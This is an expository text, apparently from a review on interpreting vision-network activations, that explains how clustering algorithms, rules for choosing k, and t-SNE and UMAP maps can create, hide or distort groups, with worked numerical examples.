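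Spectral clustering works on links between images. It links each image to its near neighbours, giving closer pairs more weight, and divides the images so that the division cuts little of this weight. For two groups $A$ and $B$, a common objective is the normalised cut:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

Here $\mathrm{cut}(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the groups, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ adds up the link weights of every member of $A$. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the algorithm computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links and usually runs k-means on those.

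Spectral clustering can keep together a curved group that k-means would split, but it also returns k groups whether or not they exist, and its objective favours groups of similar size. For example, suppose 100 photographs show a horse slowly turning round, and each is linked to the next with weight 1. A cut in the middle scores 1/99 + 1/99 = 0.02, and a cut that removes the last five photographs scores 1/9 + 1/189 = 0.12. The lower score is better, so the algorithm divides the continuous turn into two halves, which a reader might call "facing left" and "facing right".

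HDBSCAN finds dense regions with sparser regions between them. It first computes each point's core distance, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance between two points with

$$d_m(x,y)=\max\{\mathrm{core}_m(x),\ \mathrm{core}_m(y),\ d(x,y)\},$$

so that points in sparse regions are far from everything. Single linkage on these new distances gives a tree. HDBSCAN ignores branches with fewer points than a minimum cluster size, keeps the branches that persist most strongly as the density threshold changes, and labels the remaining points as noise.

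HDBSCAN can find groups of any shape, and the researcher doesn't set k. But the minimum cluster size also affects which groups appear. With a minimum of 100, the 50 drain images cannot form a cluster, however distinct they are, while with a minimum of 5, chance clumps can count as clusters. By default, common implementations also rule out a result with only one cluster, so they either split one large group into several clusters or label it as noise. Distances between high-dimensional activations are nearly equal, which makes dense and sparse regions hard to tell apart, and HDBSCAN may label most of the images as noise.

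### Rules for choosing k

A researcher can't choose k by minimising $W$, because $W$ keeps falling as k rises and reaches zero when every image has its own cluster. The elbow rule is to plot $W$ against k and choose the k at which the curve flattens. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe this rule as statistical folklore.

However, the curve also flattens when the data has no groups. For points spread evenly along a line, $W$ falls in proportion to $1/k^2$, from 100 to 25, 11 and 6 as $k$ goes from 1 to 4, which looks like an elbow at two or three. Schubert found similar curves for three clear groups, uniform data and a single Gaussian. How sharp the elbow looks also depends on how the researcher scales the axes, because $k$ and $W$ have no common unit.

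With many dimensions, the elbow can be too faint to see. In the earlier example, two groups in 2,048 dimensions have centres 10 standard deviations apart. If the groups are equal in size, the correct split lowers $W$ by only 1.2%.

Another common rule is to choose the k with the highest average silhouette score. The score needs at least two clusters, so this rule can never show that the data form a single group. For the six evenly spaced points, the average score is 0.51 for two clusters and 0.42 for three equal ones, so the rule selects two. The two real groups in 2,048 dimensions scored only about 0.01.

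The silhouette rule also tends to hide groups within groups. Suppose the average distance is 1 between photographs of the same breed, 2 between breeds of one species and 10 between dogs and cats, and each species has two equally common breeds. With k = 4, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.50. With k = 2, the average distance within a cluster is 1.5, and the score is (10 − 1.5)/10 = 0.85. The rule therefore selects k = 2, which merges the breeds within each species even though the activations separate them.

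Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the fall in $W$ with what one would expect if there were no groups. Their gap statistic is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}^*[\log W_k]-\log W_k,$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over simulated datasets without groups, usually uniform ones. The rule selects the smallest k for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge\mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$. The term $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation among the simulations.

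This rule avoids the error with the single Gaussian. Going from one cluster to two multiplies $W$ by 0.36 for the Gaussian but by 0.25 for the uniform reference data, so the gap falls by 0.37 and the rule selects k = 1.

The answer still depends on the reference data. Suppose a single Gaussian group forms a thin diagonal streak in two dimensions, and the researcher simulates uniform data in a square box that spans the range of each coordinate. Cutting the box in half multiplies $W$ by 0.625, while cutting the streak in half multiplies it by about 0.36. The gap therefore rises by 0.54, and the rule wrongly selects two groups. Aligning the box with the principal axes fixes this case, but not the case where a single group follows a curve.

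Information criteria reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for a mixture model is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log n,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of images. The researcher chooses the k with the lowest BIC.

Using BIC to choose the number of clusters can miss real groups when there are few images. In 50 dimensions, each extra Gaussian with its own full covariance matrix adds 1,326 parameters. With 200 images, a second Gaussian lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-probability by more than 17.6 per image. Two equal groups with centres 10 standard deviations apart raise it by only about 0.9, and overfitting adds a few more units, so the BIC is lower for one group than for two.

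With many images, BIC can instead favor more clusters than there are groups. Suppose the data form one slightly skewed group, and adding a second cloud to the model improves the log-probability by 0.01 per image. With 10,000 images the gain in BIC is 200, far below the penalty of about 12,200. With a million images the gain is 20,000, which exceeds the penalty of about 18,300, so BIC selects two clusters only because the researcher collected more of the same kind of data.

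Schubert tried many rules for choosing k on simulated data. The table lists the k that some of them gave for 25 round groups, uniform data and a single Gaussian. He allowed up to 100 clusters for the first dataset and up to 25 for the other two.

| Rule | 25 groups | Uniform | One Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow (the Kneedle algorithm) | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Silhouette | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Gap statistic | 30 | 21 | 1 |
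| BIC, original k-means version | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| BIC, corrected version | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The elbow result also depends on the range of k tested. When Schubert halved the maximum k for the first dataset and lowered it to 10 for the others, Kneedle chose 8, 4 and 4. The gap statistic's results for the first two datasets varied with the random seed. The corrected BIC chose the right k each time, but the round clusters in these datasets fit the model it assumes, and a vision network's activations may not. The two BIC rows differ only because of an apparent error in the original formula, so a researcher who reports "k chosen by BIC" should also say which version the software uses.

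Schubert recommends choosing the number of clusters, k, with the gap statistic, BIC or a ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster variance rather than the elbow method, but he also argues that no k is optimal and that several may be interesting. Nguyen and Kornblith try several values of k, multiplying the known number of finer classes by factors from 1 to 10 in case the activations have structure beyond the labels. Reporting results for a range of k makes it easier to see whether a conclusion depends on one value.

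### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Some of this disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers any rule that takes the distances between a set of points and returns a partition of them. He sets out three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances makes the rule return it.
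- Consistency: shrinking distances within the clusters and stretching distances between them does not change the partition.

For two or more points, no rule satisfies all three.

The dogs and cats illustrate the proof. By richness, some distances make the rule return the four breeds, and others make it return the two species. By consistency, the rule must then return the breeds whenever distances within breeds are small enough and all others are large enough. For the same reason, it must return the species whenever distances within species are small enough and those between species are large enough.

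We can choose distances that are tiny within breeds, moderate between breeds of one species and huge between species, so that the rule returns the species. If we then multiply them all by a number that makes the moderate distances large but leaves the tiny ones small, the rule must return the breeds. But scale invariance requires it to still return the species.

A clustering method can satisfy any two of richness, scale invariance and consistency, as Kleinberg shows with single linkage. Single linkage violates only richness if it stops at k clusters, only scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

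K-means with a fixed k violates richness, and Kleinberg proves that it also violates consistency. His proof uses a large group and a small one, like the X-rays. Suppose 950 common images are all 1 apart, 50 rare images nearly coincide, and every common image is 1.1 from every rare one. Each cluster's centre is one of its members, as in Kleinberg's version. With k = 2, the best partition separates the rare images, which gives a total squared distance of 949, compared with about 1,008 when both centres are among the common images.

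If we then split the common images into two halves and shrink the distances within each half to 0.1, separating the rare images leaves about 480, while separating the two halves leaves about 70. The rare group therefore no longer appears as a separate cluster, although none of its own distances have changed.

Training can change distances in this way. Suppose a researcher retrains the network with finer labels that distinguish two kinds of common image, and those images then form two tight groups. If the researcher clusters the features of both networks with k = 2, they might report that the retrained network had lost the rare group, when it had only learned more about the common one.

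One reply to the theorem is that practical goals don't require all three conditions. A researcher who wants exactly five regions per photograph doesn't need richness. Consistency is also open to dispute, because once each breed forms a very tight cluster, it seems reasonable to divide the species into breeds. Kleinberg shows that a rule can satisfy all three conditions if consistency is weakened to let the new partition either subdivide the old clusters or merge them. The theorem is therefore no reason to dismiss every clustering as arbitrary, but it does rule out an all-purpose method that would make these choices for researchers.

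### NAVE with a different k or algorithm

The comparisons of training sets in NAVE used k = 5. An appendix to the paper by Boubekki and colleagues repeats some of them with k = 3 and k = 7. The table shows the hit rates for locating objects, in per cent, in the order k = 3, 5 and 7:

| Network | VOC07 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, untrained | 52.6, 45.2, 41.7 | 49.4, 48.0, 45.5 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet labels | 62.0, 68.7, 66.0 | 53.6, 64.1, 66.1 |
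| ViT-S, DINOv2 | 63.2, 66.0, 61.5 | 54.7, 65.1, 66.9 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 49.6, 44.1, 39.8 | 50.0, 48.6, 45.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 53.2, 52.1, 44.1 | 45.4, 57.3, 60.0 |

On COCO20k, the ImageNet-trained ViT-S beats the untrained one by 4.2 points at k = 3, 16.1 at k = 5 and 20.6 at k = 7. The trained network scores higher at every k on all three photo collections, so the direction of the difference is well supported, but its size depends heavily on k. A researcher who had used only k = 3 could have reported that training made little difference on COCO20k.

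Some model rankings reverse as the number of clusters, k, changes. On COCO20k, ViT-B beats ResNet-50 by 4.6 points at k = 3 but trails it by 14.5 at k = 7. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that the small transformer trained on ImageNet labels locates objects best overall, but at k = 3 the DINOv2 version is about a point ahead on all three datasets.

They also state that k = 5 works best overall. This holds for six of the nine networks on VOC07, but eight do best with k = 3 on VOC12, and seven do best with k = 7 on COCO20k. Differences between the photographs probably explain much of this, since a picture with many objects needs more regions than a picture with one. So no single k gives a neutral comparison across collections.

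ViT-B still does poorly with three or seven clusters. Boubekki and colleagues suggested that it may divide objects into smaller parts. Its scores do improve with fewer clusters, which would fit this explanation if larger clusters reunited the parts, but the untrained network's scores improve in the same way. The appendix gives no results at other values of k for the networks trained on STL-10 and chest X-rays, so the finding that they do no better than an untrained network is based only on k = 5.

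The choice of k also affects whether a person appears to be missing. Boubekki and colleagues took a photograph of someone in front of a car, ran NAVE on it twenty times for each of three ResNet-18 networks, and averaged the coloured segmentations. For the network trained on ImageNet, the person's outline was visible at both k = 5 and k = 10. For the network trained on STL-10, the outline blended into the objects behind the person at k = 5 but was visible at k = 10. The untrained network did not show the outline.

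They conclude that only the ImageNet network can detect the person because, they say, only ImageNet has a "person" class. They attribute the STL-10 outline at k = 10 to colour. The colour explanation is possible but unconvincing on the evidence given, since an untrained network also preserves some colour information yet showed no outline. Rerunning the test on a grey version of the photograph would check this more directly.

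The example is also a poor test of whether a network can find a concept absent from its training set. The photograph comes from STL-10's training data, so the STL-10 network had probably seen this person, though without a label for people. As described earlier, ImageNet's labels also leave out most of the people in its images.

Changing the algorithm matters too. In another test, Boubekki and colleagues replaced k-means with PCA, using five components instead of five clusters. In their PCA segmentations, each position belongs to the component with the largest absolute value. Two patches with values of +5 and −5 on the same component can therefore end up in the same segment, although they are at opposite ends of it. The hit rates with k-means and then with PCA were:

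| Network | VOC07 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S | 62.7 → 59.0 | 60.6 → 58.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 65.9 → 68.8 | 65.1 → 67.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S with registers | 66.5 → 70.3 | 65.7 → 67.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 63.8 → 61.2 | 63.5 → 65.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B with registers | 65.7 → 62.7 | 65.1 → 68.5 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 59.2 → 58.2 | 57.3 → 56.8 |

PCA does better than k-means in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. Boubekki and colleagues call the difference between DINO and DINOv2 remarkably small. For the small transformers, it is 3.2 points with k-means but 9.8 with PCA on VOC07, and 4.5 with k-means but 9.5 with PCA on COCO20k. The apparent effect of DINOv2's much larger training set and other changes therefore depends partly on how the researcher groups the activations.

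## How t-SNE and UMAP create and hide clusters

Many researchers plot the activations with t-SNE or UMAP and look for groups by eye instead of choosing a clustering algorithm and a value of k. Both methods also have settings, and both arrange the points by repeatedly pulling some together and pushing others apart. This process can put a wide gap between groups whose activations barely differ, and it can break up or blend groups whose activations differ clearly.

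### How t-SNE makes a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It starts by turning the distances between activations into affinities, which are weights that are large for near neighbours. The weight that image $i$ gives to image $j$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and each image has its own. The researcher sets a single number, the perplexity (30 by default in common software), and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that satisfies

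$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\neq i} p_{j|i}\ln p_{j|i}\Big)=\text{perplexity}.$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that get appreciable weight. Suppose three images lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 10 from a given image. If $2\sigma_i^2=1$, their weights are 0.73, 0.27 and nearly 0, and the perplexity is 1.8. If $2\sigma_i^2=10$, the weights are 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18, and the perplexity is 2.8.

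Averaging the two directions gives one affinity per pair, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, and over all ordered pairs these add up to 1. The points $y_i$ on the map have affinities too, but with a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE measures similarity between points on the map with Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". This distribution falls much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian, so a moderate distance between activations can become a large distance on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has far less room than a high-dimensional space, and the points would otherwise crowd together.

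t-SNE then looks for map positions that make the $q_{ij}$ resemble the $p_{ij}$, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The divergence penalises separating neighbours more directly than placing dissimilar points together. A pair of neighbours that the map has separated, with $p$ = 0.01 and $q$ = 0.001, adds 0.023 to the sum. A pair of dissimilar points that the map has placed close together, with $p$ = 0.001 and $q$ = 0.01, changes the sum by only −0.002. The penalty for this second error is indirect. Because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1, a higher $q$ for one pair lowers $q$ for others, which increases their terms in the sum.

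The algorithm usually starts from small random positions and moves every point a little in the direction that lowers the divergence, many times over. The gradient for one point is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_{j\neq i}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}.$$

Two points attract each other when $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other when it is smaller. For roughly the first 250 steps, the software multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, originally 4 and now often 12. This phase, called early exaggeration, pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move past each other. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) point out in *Cluster and then Embed* that it can also form false clusters if the data have only weak clusters and the phase runs too long.

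### How UMAP makes a map

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville published in 2018, starts from a neighbour graph. The researcher sets n_neighbors, written $k$ in this subsection only, and the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image. If $d_{i1}$ is the distance from image $i$ to the nearest of them, its similarity to neighbour $j$ is

$$\mu_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-d_{i1}}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

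and zero for every image outside the list. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that these similarities add up to $\log_2 k$, which is 3.9 for the default $k$ = 15. The nearest neighbour always has similarity 1, however far away it is. UMAP then combines the two directions into a single similarity $\mu_{ij}$, which satisfies $1-\mu_{ij}=(1-\mu_{i\to j})(1-\mu_{j\to i})$.

UMAP defines the similarity of two points on the map as $\nu_{ij}=1/(1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b})$, where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their positions. It derives $a$ and $b$ from the setting min_dist, roughly the distance below which two points count as fully similar. A small min_dist lets neighbours pack into dense clumps, and a large one spreads them out. The neighbour graph doesn't change, so how dense a clump looks depends partly on this setting.

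The optimisation goes through the graph many times. In each pass, the algorithm

1. picks each linked pair with a probability that equals its similarity,
2. pulls the two points together,
3. draws a few other points at random, five by default, and pushes the first point away from them.

Step 3, negative sampling, saves the algorithm from computing the repulsion between all pairs. It also changes what UMAP optimises. The published objective is

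$$-\sum_{i<j}\big[\mu_{ij}\log\nu_{ij}+(1-\mu_{ij})\log(1-\nu_{ij})\big],$$

which is lowest when the map reproduces every similarity exactly. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the average effect of the sampling. With $m$ random points per pull and $n$ images, the weight on repulsion is not $1-\mu_{ij}$ but

$$r_{ij}=\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n},$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of image $i$'s similarities. (Strictly, this describes a version that pushes both points apart, but they found that this changes the maps little.) On a dataset of worm cells, the published weight averaged 0.9999, while the largest effective weight was 0.0043.

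With so little repulsion, UMAP's target for the similarity of two images in the map is $\mu_{ij}/(\mu_{ij}+r_{ij})$. For 10,000 images with $d_i$ = 3.9 and $m$ = 5, $r_{ij}$ is about 0.002, so a neighbour with similarity 1 has a target of 0.998 and one with similarity 0.05 has a target of 0.96. This almost removes the twentyfold difference, so all that matters is whether two images are linked in the graph. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this by reversing the similarities, so that the farthest of each cell's listed neighbours counted as the most similar. The map hardly changed, and they thought it was, if anything, better.

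The same analysis used UMAP to make a two-dimensional map of 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. The points were already two-dimensional, and UMAP started from their correct positions, but it still narrowed the ring almost to a line because every linked pair had a target similarity near 1. Thin curves on a UMAP plot are therefore weak evidence that the images form a one-dimensional sequence.

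The published objective would not necessarily work better. For the ring, it gives a lower loss to a layout whose points are all infinitely far apart (62,959) than to UMAP's result (70,235). *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) also reports that directly optimising this objective produces too much repulsion.

### Why added distance makes no difference to t-SNE

Suppose we add a constant $C$ to every squared distance $D_{ij}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$. The weights become

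$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}.$$

The factor with $C$ cancels for every value of $\sigma_i$, so the perplexity at each $\sigma_i$ is the same as before. The search then selects the same bandwidth, and the affinities and the objective do not change. Multiplying every distance by the same number also leaves the affinities and the objective unchanged, because the bandwidths scale in proportion.

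We can construct activations with these larger distances by giving each image its own new coordinate, in which it has the value $\sqrt{C/2}$ and all other images have 0. Any two images then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C$ to their squared distance.

Suppose two groups of points have squared distances of 1 within each group and 100 between them. The distances are then 1 and 10, and the silhouette score is 0.90. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 100.0 and 100.5 and lowers the silhouette score to 0.005. t-SNE still produces exactly the same map for both datasets if it starts from the same positions.

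Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove a general version of this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For any dataset whose groups have a silhouette score $S$, and any fraction $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset in which the same groups score $\varepsilon S$ and t-SNE has exactly the same stationary maps at every perplexity. A stationary map is one where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to zero.

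Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. The two plots were nearly impossible to tell apart, although the groups in the impostor data were far less separated. Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality, but Bergam and colleagues could still produce similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

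However, the impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. A clean gap on a t-SNE map can therefore reflect a real difference in which cells are closest to each other, but its width cannot show how large that difference is.

Similar t-SNE maps of two networks are not evidence that the difference in their training data had no effect. Suppose a researcher trains one network with photographs of people and another without them, and both maps show a clear clump of people. In the activations, the silhouette score for images of people might still be 0.5 for the first network and 0.02 for the second.

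### When ignoring the constant helps

t-SNE's indifference to added distance can also be an advantage, because high-dimensional noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. In the example with two groups, suppose the network also produces independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 2,000 dimensions. The noise adds $2\times 2{,}000\times 0.25=1{,}000$ to a typical squared distance, give or take about 32. The silhouette score falls from 0.90 to about 0.05, although the noise has nothing to do with the groups. t-SNE cancels the common 1,000, and what remains is a difference of about 100 between the groups, three times the fluctuation.

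Bergam and colleagues show the effect with samples from two Gaussians in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rises, the distances between samples become more alike, but the t-SNE plot keeps its two clusters. Here the plot reflects the two groups better than the silhouette score does. The word "exaggerates" in their title is fair for the distance between the groups relative to their width in all dimensions together, but less fair for the existence of two groups.

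### Nearly identical data, very different plots

Because a constant added to every squared distance cancels out in t-SNE, datasets with nearly identical distances can produce very different maps. Suppose t-SNE can produce a ring from one dataset and five separate clumps from another with the same number of points. If both datasets are shrunk until their distances are tiny, and 1 is then added to every squared distance, all the distances in both become almost exactly 1. t-SNE can still produce the ring from one and the five clumps from the other. Bergam and colleagues prove that this works for any two maps t-SNE can produce for the same number of points, and that the squared distances can agree to within any percentage, however small. With 200 points, they drew very different maps from datasets whose distances differed by no more than about 1%.

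Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if all distances are exactly equal, the best possible t-SNE map puts every point in the same place. But if the distances differ slightly and the perplexity is well below the number of points, t-SNE has to weight some neighbours more heavily than others. It does this by shrinking the bandwidths until the slight differences in distance become large differences in weight.

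It is less clear how often this happens with real activations. Bergam and colleagues chose the 1% changes deliberately, and an accidental change of that size would probably not produce a clean ring. The danger is greatest when distance concentration makes all distances similar. When a few directions hold most of the variance, as they often do in vision networks, the distances differ much more and the theorem implies little about small changes. Still, two training runs on the same data always give slightly different distances, so a researcher who sees different plots from two networks should first check how much the plots differ between runs.

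### One added point

Bergam and colleagues found that adding a single point can hide the clusters in a t-SNE map. They sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. PCA showed both groups with and without the extra point.

The added point is an extreme case of a hub. If the two groups have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 10 apart, as in the earlier example, the average squared distance is 4,000 within a group and 4,100 between groups. But the squared distance from any point to the overall mean, where the added point lies, is only about 2,025, so the added point becomes every other point's nearest neighbour.

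With a perplexity of 30, the added point gets about 54% of each other point's weight. To reach that perplexity, t-SNE needs a wide bandwidth that spreads the remaining 46% over hundreds of points. At this bandwidth, a member of a point's own group gets only about 1.4 times as much weight as a member of the other group. Without the added point, the bandwidth is much narrower and the ratio is several times larger.

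Bergam and colleagues prove a stronger result for a perplexity of 1, where t-SNE gives all the weight to each point's nearest neighbour. They construct one dataset with a silhouette score of 0 for every grouping and another whose two groups score 0.42. After one extra point is added at the mean of each dataset, t-SNE has the same objective for both.

These points were placed deliberately, but averaged images and near-blank images might have a similar effect if their activations lie near the mean. The effect also occurs with real data. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from a language model, and added 220 points that were averages of existing ones. The silhouette score of the topics on the map fell by about half. The article vectors resemble the activations of a vision network, at least in form.

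### What happens to outliers

Outliers, or points far from all the others, have almost the opposite effect. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 outliers to the same news articles, the five topics stayed as clear as before, but the outliers blended in with them.

An outlier is nearly the same distance from all the other points, so its squared distances share a large constant, which cancels when t-SNE normalizes its weights. The outlier therefore gets neighbours like any other point. Its affinities add up to at least $1/(2n)$, half the average for all points, no matter how far away it is, which is enough to keep it near the rest of the map.

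Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the widest empty gap between it and the other points by the largest distance between any two of those other points. (If that distance is less than 1, they divide by 1.) They prove that no stationary t-SNE map of a large dataset can show a value above about 3.27, even if the value in the data is a million. In practice, the values in the maps rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary records, while t-SNE mixed them in.

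t-SNE can absorb outliers into clusters, so a researcher who uses it to look for corrupted images, or for images unlike anything in the training set, could miss them. Worse, someone who inspects a cluster may take an outlier's presence there as evidence that the network represents it similarly to the other images.

### Which of these failures UMAP shares

Bergam and colleagues repeated several tests with UMAP. Its maps of the blood cells and their impostor had similar clusters in different positions, so the added distance had some effect. Damrich and Hamprecht's analysis suggests why the effect was small. Adding a constant to every squared distance changes neither the order of the neighbours nor the graph. It changes only the similarities, and UMAP makes little use of them.

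UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE on the 200 nearly equidistant points. It also tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge. This sometimes made the topics of the news articles less distinct.

In a sample of 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single point at the mean disrupted UMAP much less than t-SNE, although adding several could change the shape of UMAP's clusters considerably. The neighbour graph probably explains this too. One added point takes up one of the 15 places in each list of neighbours, and the other 14 links keep almost all their weight, whereas in t-SNE the added point can take more than half of the weight.

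### False clumps at low perplexity

Low perplexity is a common cause of false clusters in t-SNE maps, as Wattenberg and colleagues pointed out in 2016. In the extreme case, a perplexity of 1, each point attracts only its nearest neighbour. Suppose 300 points lie at random along a line, with no groups. These attractions link the points into separate fragments, each containing exactly one pair of mutual nearest neighbours, separated by a gap shorter than the gaps on either side. A random gap has a one in three chance of being shorter than both adjacent gaps, so the points form about 100 fragments, averaging three points each. Nothing attracts one fragment to another, so repulsion drives them apart.

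At a t-SNE perplexity of 2 or 5, the fragments are larger and look more like real clusters. The images in a fragment are near neighbours and often similar, so it is easy to give each fragment a plausible name. A low n_neighbors setting in UMAP carries the same risk, because a graph with few links per image is more likely to break into pieces.

Raising the perplexity reduces this problem but can hide small groups. If a group has 20 images and the perplexity is 100, t-SNE must link each of them with positive weight to at least 80 images outside the group. When the perplexity reaches $n-1$, all weights are equal, and the best map is a single point.

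### Clusters that t-SNE fails to show

Choosing a reasonable perplexity doesn't always reveal the clusters. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE does not show. The datasets range from 58,000 nine-dimensional sensor readings from the space shuttle to 11 million simulated particle collisions. Yang and colleagues checked that the clusters were there by sorting the table of input affinities by cluster, and the large affinities fell into blocks along the diagonal. t-SNE still produced a single ball or a diamond full of small fragments.

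They then tried to repair the maps of the three smallest datasets. Changing the perplexity between 10 and 150 did not help. Two other optimisation methods usually reached a lower divergence, but the maps were no better. Stochastic cluster embedding, a different method, showed the clusters clearly, even though its maps had a higher t-SNE divergence. The problem for these datasets is therefore t-SNE's objective, and a longer or more careful run would not solve it.

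The size of the datasets may contribute to this failure. In a cluster of 20,000 points with a perplexity of 30, each point attracts only about 0.15% of its own cluster, so there is little attraction to hold distant parts of the cluster together. None of the five datasets consists of activations from a vision network, and how often the failure affects such activations is unknown. But the result is enough to invalidate the common inference that a network has not learned to separate two kinds of image because its t-SNE map does not separate them.

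### Sizes, gaps and starting positions

Cluster areas on a map are also unreliable. Suppose two clusters have the same number of images and the same shape, but the distances in one are ten times as large. t-SNE gives the images in that cluster bandwidths ten times as large, so the affinities within the two clusters are identical and the map shows them at about the same size. A class of nearly identical product photographs can therefore look as varied as a class of street scenes. UMAP also adapts its scale to each point. According to Damrich and Hamprecht, earlier work by Narayan and colleagues found that UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones.

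The gaps between clusters are also hard to interpret. If $2\sigma_i^2=2$, the exponential in the weight formula is about $10^{-22}$ for a squared distance of 100 and about $10^{-87}$ for 400, both effectively zero. There is therefore almost no attraction between two clusters whether they are 10 or 20 apart, and the gap on the map depends on repulsion and on where the points started.

No method can always draw the gaps between clusters correctly, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other. Coda and colleagues generated 5,000 points in ten groups, with equal distances between all pairs of group centres. t-SNE put some groups in a ring around the others, so some pairs looked close together and others far apart.

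Coda and colleagues consider the relative positions of clusters meaningless when t-SNE starts from random positions. UMAP usually starts from a layout computed from the neighbour graph, and this layout already has a sensible large-scale arrangement. Damrich and Hamprecht report that Kobak and Linderman (2021) attribute UMAP's better preservation of global structure to this start, and that t-SNE also captures more of the global structure when it starts in a similar way. Many users had credited the advantage to UMAP itself.

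If two networks' maps both started from random layouts, one may place dogs next to cats and the other may place dogs next to horses for reasons unrelated to the networks. Starting both maps from a PCA layout removes this source of variation, but the gaps between clusters still do not measure distance in the networks' feature spaces.

Starting positions matter because t-SNE's objective has many stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, study data with rotational symmetry, such as points spread evenly over a disc. They find infinitely many stationary maps that are not rotated or reflected copies of each other, and some show clusters that the data do not have. The result depends on two unproved conjectures. The stationary maps also may not be minima, in which case gradient descent may move away from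 them.

### What the guarantees cover

There are also proofs that t-SNE shows clusters that exist. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that early exaggeration makes the points of a well-separated cluster contract towards each other. Their proof did not rule out that different clusters contract to the same place. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap under two conditions. For some number $b$ for each cluster and a constant $\gamma$ for the whole dataset:

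- Every squared distance within the cluster is at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has slightly more than half of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
- Every squared distance between clusters is at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger of their two values of $b$.

No cluster may be much smaller than the average. Under these conditions, t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably draws every cluster separately.

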